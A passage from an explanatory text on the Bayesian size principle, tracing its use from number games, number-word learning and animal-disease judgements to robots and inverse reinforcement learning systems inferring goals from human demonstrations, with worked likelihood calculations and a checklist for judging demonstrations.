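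P(h) ∝ |h|^(φ−1).

When φ is 1, every interval is equally likely at the start. A φ below 1 favours short intervals, and a φ above 1 favours long ones.

Under strong sampling, n examples have a likelihood of |h|^(−n) for any interval h that contains them all. If the prior is proportional to |h|^(φ−1), the posterior is proportional to |h|^(φ−1−n). Lowering φ by one has the same effect on the posterior as adding one more example inside the range of the existing ones, so a prior that strongly favors short intervals works like a set of imaginary earlier observations.

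A learner who assumes weak sampling can generalize as narrowly as one who assumes strong sampling. Navarro and colleagues plot generalization curves for a weak-sampling learner with a φ of 0.05, and beyond the examples these sag in nearly the same way as the curves for strong sampling. With a φ of 3, they bulge outwards instead, so the shape of a single curve gives very little evidence about which kind of sampling the learner assumes.

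The three hormone ranges from earlier show how to tell the size principle from a prior that favors narrow ranges. One doctor assumes strong sampling and gives the three ranges equal priors. Another assumes weak sampling but gives the narrow, medium and wide ranges priors of 16/21, 4/21 and 1/21. Every patient they see has a level between 55 and 64, and the table gives the probability that each doctor assigns to a level of 67 being healthy.

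| Patients seen | Strong sampling, even priors | Weak sampling, prior for narrow ranges |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43% | 24% |
| 2 | 24% | 24% |
| 4 | 6% | 24% |
| 8 | 0.4% | 24% |

After two patients, the doctors agree about every hormone level on the scale. They differ only when the number of patients changes. Under weak sampling, another patient inside the range doesn't change the odds among the three hypotheses, so no fixed prior can make the weak-sampling figures fall. Navarro and colleagues therefore measured each person's generalizations at three sample sizes.

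One test of the difference is to plot a learner's log odds (in bits) for a smaller hypothesis h1 over a larger one h2 against the number of examples. The points should fall on a straight line. The prior determines its intercept, and the size ratio determines its slope. The slope is log2(|h2|/|h1|) under strong sampling, zero under weak sampling, and between those values in the mixed model.

A simplicity prior and a prior for small sets both affect only a learner's initial beliefs, so the way generalization narrows with more examples can't show which prior the learner has. An experimenter can tell them apart by comparing sets of the same size that have different descriptions. "Powers of two" and "powers of two with 37 in place of 32" both have six members and fit 16, 8, 2 and 64. The odds people give on one against the other reflect their prior directly, and further examples that fit both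 should leave those odds unchanged.

The test assumes that the prior stays fixed while the examples arrive. This may fail if people start to suspect that the examples were chosen deliberately, or if they carry something over from an earlier trial. A rising line also does not prove that people weigh the sizes of hypotheses, since comparing the examples closely could make generalization narrow too.

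### Learning to count

Several models of learning combine a simplicity prior with a likelihood that favours definite predictions. Piantadosi, Tenenbaum and Goodman (2012), in *Bootstrapping in a language of thought*, used this combination to model how children learn number words.

Children can recite "one, two, three" up to six or more before they know what the words mean. They learn the meaning of "one" first, then "two", then "three" and sometimes "four". A child who knows only "one" and "two" gives one or two objects correctly when asked, but hands over a bunch for any larger number. After roughly a year, at about three and a half, children seem to work out all the remaining words at once.

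In the model, each hypothesis is a small computer program that takes a set of objects and returns a number word. The programs are built from operations that a young child might have, such as checking whether a set has exactly one object, removing an object from a set, and moving to the next word in the counting list. One program returns "one" for a single object, "two" for a pair and nothing for larger sets. Another counts properly. It returns "one" for a single object, and for a larger set it removes an object, applies itself to the rest, and returns the word after that result in the counting list.

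The prior favours short programs that reuse their parts, and it separately penalises recursive programs, which call themselves. The likelihood depends on how definite a program's answer is. With ten number words and the settings in the main simulation, a program that returns no answer gives each word a probability of 0.1. A program that returns a word gives that word 0.775 and each of the others 0.025, to allow for misunderstandings. When the correct word is "four", a program that returns "four" therefore has nearly eight times the likelihood of one that returns no answer, and a program that returns no answer has four times the likelihood of one that returns a wrong word.

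Piantadosi and colleagues present this likelihood as a use of the size principle. Size here is the number of words a program allows, not the number of items in a concept, so the likelihood isn't literally (1/|h|)^n. But the idea is the same, because a program that allows ten words must spread its probability over all of them.

The simulated learner heard number words about as often as they occur in English speech to children between 20 and 40 months old. At first, simple programs that ignore most number words did best. The learner then went through the same stages as children, learning "one", then "two", then "three", before suddenly switching to the counting program. After 200 observations, the best counting program was tens of thousands of times as probable as a program that could handle only the first three words.

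The switch is the same kind of crossover as in the number game. In the main simulation, the penalty for recursion is a factor of about 70 billion, or 36 bits. Each set of four or more objects favors the counting program over one that stops at three by about 1.8 bits on average. If the two programs were otherwise equally long, about 20 such sets would offset the penalty. People talk about four or more things much less often than about one or two, so a learner takes a while to encounter 20 such sets.

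More data moved this learner towards a more complex program, because the likelihood came to outweigh the prior that had kept it at the early stages.

In other cases, the prior has to make the choice alone. Critics of this kind of theory had asked why children don't conclude that the numbers start again at some point, so that "eleven" means one. If the restart comes at a very large number, a child will never see a set that tells such a system apart from ordinary counting. Both systems make the same definite predictions about every set the child does see, so the likelihoods are equal. In the model, the system that restarts loses because it takes a longer program. (At least one child has apparently held such a theory, and told an interviewer that the numbers go back to zero after "million and ninety-nine".)

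The simulations show that a learner with these two ingredients could go through the same stages as children, but not that children compute anything similar. Piantadosi and colleagues also had to choose the recursion penalty. With no extra penalty, the learner switched to counting much too early, soon after "one", and with a very large penalty it stayed at four for a long time. A wide range of values in between gives roughly the right order of stages, but the model can't predict when the switch will happen.

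### Diseases of mammals

An earlier model shows the balance between the two terms more clearly. In *Bayesian Models of Inductive Generalization*, Sanjana and Tenenbaum studied how people judge which animals share a property, such as catching an unfamiliar disease. They used people's similarity ratings for ten mammals to build a tree of 19 clusters, from single species up to all ten together. A hypothesis could be one cluster or a combination of two or three, because a disease might affect unrelated groups.

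The prior favours hypotheses that use few clusters, and the likelihood is the usual (1/|h|)^n, where |h| is the number of species in the hypothesis. One big cluster can cover any set of examples with a simple but large hypothesis, while a separate cluster for each species gives the smallest possible hypothesis but a complicated one.

Suppose that a chimp and a squirrel both catch the disease, and that each additional cluster divides a hypothesis's prior probability by nine. "All ten mammals" uses one cluster and has a likelihood of 1/100. "Chimps and squirrels only" uses two clusters and has a likelihood of 1/4. The likelihoods favour the smaller set by 25 to 1, and the penalty for its extra cluster reduces the odds to about 2.8 to 1. If another chimp then catches the disease, the likelihoods favour the smaller set by 125 to 1. The penalty stays the same, so the odds rise to about 14 to 1.

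Simplicity here depends on which clusters people have. When Sanjana and Tenenbaum replaced the tree based on people's ratings with the animals' evolutionary tree, the model's predictions became much worse.

One experiment separated the size term from the prior. In the experiment, 24 people imagined they were training as vets, saw examples of animals with new diseases, and judged how likely horses were to catch each disease. For some diseases they saw one animal, such as a chimp, and for others they saw three of the same species. Under the size principle, three sick chimps should make a disease seem more specific to chimps than one would, so horses should seem less likely to catch it.

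The judgements went in that direction for all five species tested (cows, chimps, mice, dolphins and elephants). The effect was small but statistically significant. A simplicity prior can't produce it, because three chimps fit exactly the same clusters as one chimp. Neither can the main rival model, which judges the risk to horses by the most similar animal among the examples, because a second or third chimp doesn't change that similarity.

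Otherwise the rival model did nearly as well, so most of what people did in this task doesn't depend on the size term. Sanjana and Tenenbaum also wrote the story about vets to resemble learning from randomly sampled examples. Their experiment shows that the number of examples matters when such a story suggests strong sampling. Fernbach's later results with arguments about animals suggest that people rely less on the number of examples when they have no such cue.

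## When human demonstrations are strongly sampled

The vets learned from sick animals, but a learner can also learn from what people do. Suppose a household robot watches someone wipe the kitchen counter after dinner. Researchers call this a demonstration, meaning behaviour from which a learner infers a goal. A goal can be a hypothesis because the behaviours that would serve it form a set, and a demonstration is a positive example from that set. The person might want this counter clean after dinner, or every surface in the house clean at all times, and the demonstration fits both.

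When two goals both fit the demonstrations, the size principle favours the narrower one, and favours it more with each further demonstration that fits both. The robot would be right to follow the principle only if the demonstrations resemble random samples from all the behaviours that fit the person's goal.

### What strong sampling requires of a demonstrator

For behaviour, strong sampling breaks down into three conditions that someone could check.

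For a demonstration to be strongly sampled, the person's goal must have caused the behaviour, so that someone with a different goal in the same situation would have done something else. One can test this by asking the person to pursue another goal and seeing whether the behaviour changes.

The demonstrations must be independent given the goal: once the learner knows the goal, one demonstration should not help predict the next. If someone who wiped the counter from left to right on Monday nearly always does the same on Tuesday, the two demonstrations are not separate evidence about whether the direction matters.

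Finally, each acceptable behaviour must be about equally likely, or the learner must know how likely each one is. One could measure this by telling a group of people the goal and counting how often they choose each behaviour.

### The noisy-optimal demonstrator

Inverse reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning that infers goals from behaviour. It represents a goal as a reward function R, which gives every behaviour b a score. It usually assumes that people choose higher-scoring behaviours more often, but not always. The standard formula for such a noisy-optimal (or "Boltzmann-rational") demonstrator is

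P(b | R) = exp(βR(b)) / Z, where Z = Σ exp(βR(b′)), with the sum running over every available behaviour b′.

The number β measures how consistently the person pursues reward. At β = 0, the person picks at random from everything available, whatever the goal. As β grows, low-reward behaviours become rarer. Z normalizes the probabilities so that they add up to 1.

Z plays the part of size. Take 100 possible behaviours and two candidate goals. The narrow goal accepts 5 behaviours, and the broad goal accepts those 5 and 45 others. An acceptable behaviour has a reward of 1 and any other has a reward of 0. For a goal that accepts k behaviours,

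Z = k × e^β + (100 − k).

The probability of an acceptable behaviour has the same numerator, e^β, under either goal. So if the person does one of the five behaviours acceptable under both goals, the likelihood ratio is the broad goal's Z divided by the narrow goal's Z.

| β | Z, narrow goal | Z, broad goal | Odds for the narrow goal, one demonstration | Three demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
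| 0 | 100 | 100 | 1 to 1 | 1 to 1 |
| 1 | 109 | 186 | 1.7 to 1 | 5 to 1 |
| 3 | 195 | 1,054 | 5.4 to 1 | 157 to 1 |
| 5 | 837 | 7,471 | 8.9 to 1 | 711 to 1 |
| No limit | – | – | 10 to 1 | 1,000 to 1 |

As β grows without limit, the probability of unacceptable behaviour approaches 0, the probability of each acceptable behaviour approaches 1/|h|, and the ratio approaches 50/5, or 10 to 1, as in ordinary strong sampling. At β = 0 the behaviour does not depend on the goal, so it provides no evidence about it.

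Noise also weakens the evidence from a behaviour outside the narrow set. Under strong sampling, one such behaviour would rule out the narrow goal. With β at 3, a behaviour acceptable only under the broad goal favours that goal by only 3.7 to 1, because a person with the narrow goal might have done it by mistake. Such mistakes would be common, since a person with the narrow goal has 95 wrong behaviours to choose from and does something acceptable only 51% of the time.

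### Habit and convenience

The example gives all acceptable behaviours the same reward, which is rarely true of real tasks because some ways of reaching a goal are easier than others. If five of the broad goal's 50 behaviours are so convenient that people with that goal choose one of them 90% of the time, each of the five has a probability of 0.18. If the narrow goal accepts only these five, and people choose evenly among them, each has a probability of 0.20 under that goal. One demonstration therefore favours the narrow goal by 1.1 to 1 rather than 10 to 1, and twenty favour it by 8 to 1 rather than 10^20 to 1.

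If a learner knows which behaviours are convenient for the person, it can include effort in the reward function, which gives easy behaviours more weight than difficult ones in the normalizing constant Z. Otherwise, it will mistake the person's habits for requirements of the task.

Even a slight preference can make a very consistent person's demonstrations poor evidence about how far a goal extends. Suppose one of the five shared behaviours has a reward of 1.1 under both goals, and the person does it once. The evidence for the narrow goal is 5.2 to 1 when β is 3 and peaks at about 8.4 to 1 when β is between 6 and 7. It falls to 1.3 to 1 by β = 50, because someone that consistent usually picks the favourite whichever goal is true.

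### A room with few options

Z sums over only the actions available to the person. If someone who likes all fruit takes an apple from a bowl that holds only apples, that choice is no evidence about whether they like pears.

In the example with 100 behaviours, suppose the room allows only ten: five that satisfy both goals and five that satisfy only the broad goal. Even with no limit on β, a demonstration now favours the narrow goal by only 10/5, or 2 to 1. If the room allows only the five shared behaviours, the ratio is 1 to 1 after any number of demonstrations.

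The learner therefore has to measure the size of a goal among the options available to the demonstrator, which can be hard to observe. For example, a robot can see which cupboard a person opened without knowing that the other one was locked.

### Twenty demonstrations in one kitchen

Now suppose the robot watches the same person wipe the counter on 20 evenings, always in the same kitchen. It considers two goals, "wipe the counter after dinner, but only in this kitchen" and "wipe the counter after dinner in any kitchen". The robot treats the ten kitchens where the person might cook as equally likely. Each evening favours "only in this kitchen" by 10 to 1, so all 20 favour it by 10^20 to 1. Even if the robot had started out thinking "any kitchen" was 1,000 times as likely, it would now be practically certain that other kitchens don't matter.

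The 20 evenings count as at most one draw of a kitchen, not 20, because the person lives there and a single event, such as signing a lease, determined the kitchen for every evening. One draw favours the narrow goal by 10 to 1. If the reason for the kitchen had nothing to do with the goal (perhaps researchers had installed the robot's camera there), the evenings count as no draws.

The robot could instead use the mixed model, in which θ is the probability that any one example is strongly sampled. With ten kitchens, each evening's example favours the narrow goal by a factor of 1 + 9θ.

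| How the robot counts the 20 evenings | Odds for "only in this kitchen" from the evidence | Odds after a 1,000 to 1 prior for "any kitchen" |
|---|---|---|
| 20 independent draws (θ = 1) | 10^20 to 1 | 10^17 to 1 for |
| Mixed sampling, θ = 0.1 | 376,000 to 1 | 376 to 1 for |
| Mixed sampling, θ = 0.01 | 5.6 to 1 | 178 to 1 against |
| One draw | 10 to 1 | 100 to 1 against |
| No draws | 1 to 1 | 1,000 to 1 against |

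Setting θ below 1 helps, but matching a single draw would require a θ of about 0.014 after 20 evenings and about 0.0013 after 200. θ has to be this small because the mixed model treats each evening as a separate case of strong or weak sampling, whereas these evenings share one cause.

A better model would use a single variable for the whole batch to represent whether the person chose a kitchen afresh each evening or something fixed the choice in advance. If the robot starts by treating these as equally likely, the evidence for "only in this kitchen" levels off at 11 to 1, however many evenings it watches.

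If dinner ended at a different time each evening, the same recordings still give the robot 20 fairly independent observations of the hours at which the person wipes the counter. The size principle could then apply to hours but not to kitchens. One evening at a friend's house would be more informative about kitchens than another hundred at home, because if the person wiped the counter there, the robot could rule out "only in this kitchen".

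### Setting a table

Real demonstrations can combine these problems. In *Bayesian Inference of Temporal Task Specifications from Demonstrations*, Shah, Kamath and colleagues (2018) built a system that learns the rules of a task, using a likelihood inspired by the size principle. Each hypothesis is a list of clauses in temporal logic, a formal language for stating what has to happen and when. A clause can require that something holds throughout (the wrists stay away from the centrepiece), that something eventually happens (the fork is put in its place) or that events happen in a certain order (the dinner plate is put down before the small plate).

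The true size of such a hypothesis is the number of ways to do the task that satisfy the whole list. Shah and colleagues wanted a likelihood that didn't require knowledge of the setting or the demonstrator, so they counted clauses instead. N clauses can be true or false in 2^N combinations, and they are all true in only one. If all the combinations are equally likely, a demonstration that satisfies the list gets a likelihood proportional to 2^N, which doubles with every extra clause.

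*Interactive Robot Training for Non-Markov Tasks* (2020) reuses this likelihood and describes it as satisfying the size principle. The likelihood does favour more restrictive lists, but it can favour them far too strongly, and the error compounds with every demonstration. The system counts one clause for each pair of steps in an ordered chain. A four-step chain has six pairs, which multiply the likelihood by 64, though four steps can occur in only 24 orders. An eight-step chain has 28 pairs, which multiply it by about 268 million, though there are only 40,320 orders.

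In a simulation, an agent visited four places in a fixed order while avoiding five threats. The clause-counting likelihood recovered the full rules better than a size-free likelihood modelled on Tenenbaum's SIM, which favoured simple, uninformative rules. The simulation nearly meets the conditions for strong sampling, because a program generated the behaviour from the rules, and the threats appeared in new random positions each time.

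The researchers then recorded 71 demonstrations of people setting a dinner table. With one of the two priors they tried, which tends to favour longer chains of steps, the most probable hypothesis had an extra rule, that the fork must go down before the spoon. The task didn't require this order, but people had followed it in 67 of the 71 demonstrations. The 2018 paper reports that, with the other prior, the system identified the correct rules in all cases. An extended version, *Supervised Bayesian Specification Inference from Demonstrations* (Shah, Kamath and colleagues, 2021), reports only that the correct rules were always among the five most probable hypotheses.

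According to the extended version, the 71 demonstrations came from only six people. If people flipped a coin each time to choose between fork and spoon, the probability that the fork would come first in at least 67 of 71 demonstrations would be about 1 in 2 × 10^15. But if each person has a fixed habit, and either habit is equally common, the probability that all six would put the fork first is 1 in 64. Whatever explains the four exceptions, the number of independent observations about forks and spoons is probably much closer to six than to 71.

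In *Maximum Causal Entropy Specification Inference from Demonstrations*, Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia (2019) scored a task's rules by adapting inverse reinforcement learning to estimate how probable a set of rules is, rather than by counting clauses. Their method uses a model of the environment to account for which behaviours were possible. The time needed for a naive calculation grows exponentially with the length of the demonstrations, but they found a compact encoding that avoids this.

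### Showing and doing

People may also change what they do because somebody is learning from them. Ho, Littman and colleagues (2016), in *Showing versus Doing*, tested this by asking some people to do a task and others to show it. Their account of showing applies the teaching model to behaviour. The person prefers paths from which an observer, who assumes the person is simply doing the task, would infer the right goal.

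In the first experiment, 59 people moved around a grid towards one of three possible goals. Some goals had two direct routes, one of which also looked like a route to a different goal. People showing a partner the reward's location approached the goal in the more revealing way on an average of 1.8 out of 3 trials, compared with 1.1 for people just collecting rewards. Those showing a partner also swerved more on the way to the third goal, which the model had not predicted.

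The second experiment, with 58 people, used grids with orange, purple and cyan tiles. Each colour either was safe or deducted points, so there were eight possible reward functions. People doing the task took efficient routes. Those showing it stepped on a wider mix of safe colours, stayed on coloured tiles when plain ones were available, and often went back over the same tiles, averaging 1.38 return visits compared with 0.10 for the others. The two groups earned about the same number of points.

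Neither the people doing the task nor the people showing it drew at random from the acceptable paths. An efficient route may miss the purple tiles just because they are out of the way, and a learner who applies the size principle to many such routes could conclude that purple is dangerous. Walking in circles over purple tiles, by contrast, gives the learner useful information. Ho and colleagues found that a standard inverse reinforcement learning algorithm learned the rewards better from the paths of people showing the task, even though it assumes that people are just doing it.

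The repetition makes it harder to count independent examples, however. Ho, Cushman and colleagues explain elsewhere that when the actor and the observer both understand that an action is meant to communicate, each pause, repetition and exaggeration can have special meaning. Three loops over a purple tile may then be one emphatic message that purple is safe. If so, a learner who counts them as three independent choices will overstate the evidence.

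### Mistaking a doer for a teacher

Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, call a person who is just doing the task "literal". They asked whether it is worse to mistake a teacher for a literal person or a literal person for a teacher.

One of their examples is a robot that knows walking on the pavement is fine but does not know whether walking on the grass is allowed. If the grass is off limits, everyone takes the pavement. If it is allowed, a literal person is equally likely to take either, while a teacher always walks on the grass to show that it is allowed. When a robot that assumes a literal person sees someone on the pavement, the evidence favours "no walking on the grass" by 2 to 1. This is the size principle, because only one path is acceptable under that rule and two are acceptable without it. A robot that assumes a teacher becomes certain that the grass is off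 limits. If the person was actually literal, and both possibilities were equally likely at first, that conclusion will be wrong one time in three.

They proved that mistaking a literal person for a teacher is at least as bad as mistaking a teacher for a literal person, in any game where the person and the robot share the same payoff. A teacher gets results at least as good as a literal person would from a robot that assumes literal behaviour, because she aims her teaching at that robot. And when the person is literal, no robot can do better than one that assumes so.

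Milli and Dragan then tested both kinds of robot on the demonstrations from Ho and colleagues' coloured grids. Accuracy was lowest when the robot assumed teaching and the person was literal, as the proof suggests. But the robot that assumed literal behaviour also did slightly better when people were trying to teach, which the proof does not predict. (That second difference was not statistically significant.)

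Part of the explanation may be that not everyone who is asked to teach does so in the way the model predicts. The teaching model was the better fit for only 70.0% of them, while the literal model was the better fit for 89.7% of the people who were just doing the task. In simulations where only 70% of people taught, the accuracy of the robot that assumed teaching fell to 90%. This was still higher than the other robot's accuracy, so real people must also differ from the model in other ways.

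A more accurate model of people doesn't necessarily solve this. Milli and Dragan gave the robot a mixture of the two models, which predicted people's behaviour much better, but the robot's inferences did not improve. They explain how this can happen with a small example of two hidden goals and nine observed behaviours. One model gives the nine behaviours four times the probability that the other does, but when used to infer the goals from the behaviours, it gives the true goals a lower combined probability (12.5% compared with 14.8%).

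These results make strong sampling a safer assumption than helpful selection for a learner who can't tell whether someone is teaching. The comparison didn't include people whose behaviour has little to do with the goal, such as someone who always takes the pavement out of habit, so the results don't show that strong sampling is safe in general.

### Newer models of the demonstrator

Much of the recent work keeps the noisy-optimal formula but no longer assumes that one value of β fits everything a person does. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) gives a demonstrator a separate β for each feature of a task, because people attend to some features and neglect others. After a first round of demonstrations, the researchers direct the person's attention to features that the demonstrations left unclear and collect more. They assume the same reward function for both rounds but use different values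 of β, since the person attended to different features in each. A feature with a β near zero provides almost no evidence about the goal, even if it looks the same in every demonstration.

*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) adjusts β for individual observations, so that the learner gives less weight to those predicted to be unreliable. The observations are people's choices between pairs of AI outputs, though the paper suggests the method could also apply to demonstrations. Adjusting β in this way resembles letting θ vary from example to example.

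*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers people who are still learning the task. It replaces the true reward in the formula with the person's current estimate of it, and assumes that the estimate improves over time, in the sense that the total error over T steps grows more slowly than T. If the total grows no faster than the square root of T, for example, the average error after 100 steps is at most a tenth of the initial bound. The paper stresses that the noisy-optimal formula is not itself a model of learning or exploration. A beginner's early demonstrations can repeat the same misconception, so they are neither a direct result of the true goal nor independent of one another.

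A wrong value of β can be harmless. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that when a learner can scale rewards up or down, a wrong β only multiplies the inferred reward by a constant. In the example of 100 behaviours, though, the rewards are fixed at 0 and 1, so the learner can't compensate by rescaling them. If it assumes a β of 3 when the true value is 1, it will treat three demonstrations as evidence of 157 to 1 for the narrow goal, when they are worth only 5 to 1.

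Errors about the objective itself are harder to fix. The same paper shows that if the demonstrator is slightly mistaken about what the task is for, the learner inherits the bias, and no number of demonstrations removes it. The paper also excludes perfectly consistent demonstrators because its method needs some randomness in their choices to identify the reward.

The noisy-optimal formula has limits even when β is right. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) points out that the formula leads a learner with unlimited data to optimal behaviour only if people take the best action more often than any other. Someone who regularly prefers a small reward now to a larger one later may not do this. The paper's alternative requires examples of behaviour paired with known rewards. A system trained on them can learn how behaviour relates to goals without assuming that people are nearly optimal.

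Language models can also learn from a few examples in a prompt, but tests so far give little sign that they apply the size principle on their own. Padmanabhan, Misra and colleagues (2025), in *On Language Models' Sensitivity to Suspicious Coincidences*, gave five models sets of numbers or cities and found no strong tendency to favour the smallest matching concept as examples accumulated. The tendency appeared when the prompt encouraged the models to consider possible concepts, and GPT-4o came close to people's answers on numbers when the prompt listed each number's properties. Bazigaran and Sohn found that OpenAI's o1-mini needed several examples and relied on rules, with little regard for numerical closeness. Liu, Wan and Liu (2026), in *Beyond Prediction*, gave four models 100 or 200 labelled examples. The models classified 67% to 83% of new items correctly, but when asked to state the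 concept, they listed nearly every attribute as relevant. Those examples included negative ones, so this isn't a direct test of the size principle. All of these models are much older than the strongest systems of late 2026.

### Questions to ask of a set of demonstrations

Before applying the size principle to human behaviour, it is worth asking:

1. Would the person have done something else if the goal had been different? If not, the demonstration should carry no weight, however many times the person repeats it.
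2. What else could the person have done at the time? The learner should compare goals by how many of those options each one accepts.
3. Which acceptable behaviours are easiest or most familiar? If the demonstrations consist mainly of these, their actual probabilities should replace 1/|h|, and even rough estimates will do better than assuming that all are equal.
4. How many times did something settle the feature in question afresh? That is the n to use for that feature. It may be the number of people for one feature, the number of rooms for another and the number of days for a third.
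5. Did the person know that someone would learn from the demonstration, and try to help? If this is unclear, the learner should be slow to read meaning into what the person didn't do.
6. Did the person already understand the task? If the person was still learning, later demonstrations deserve more weight than early ones.
7. What new demonstration could prove the narrowest goal wrong? If nobody has tried a second kitchen, it makes more sense to arrange that than to record the first one again.
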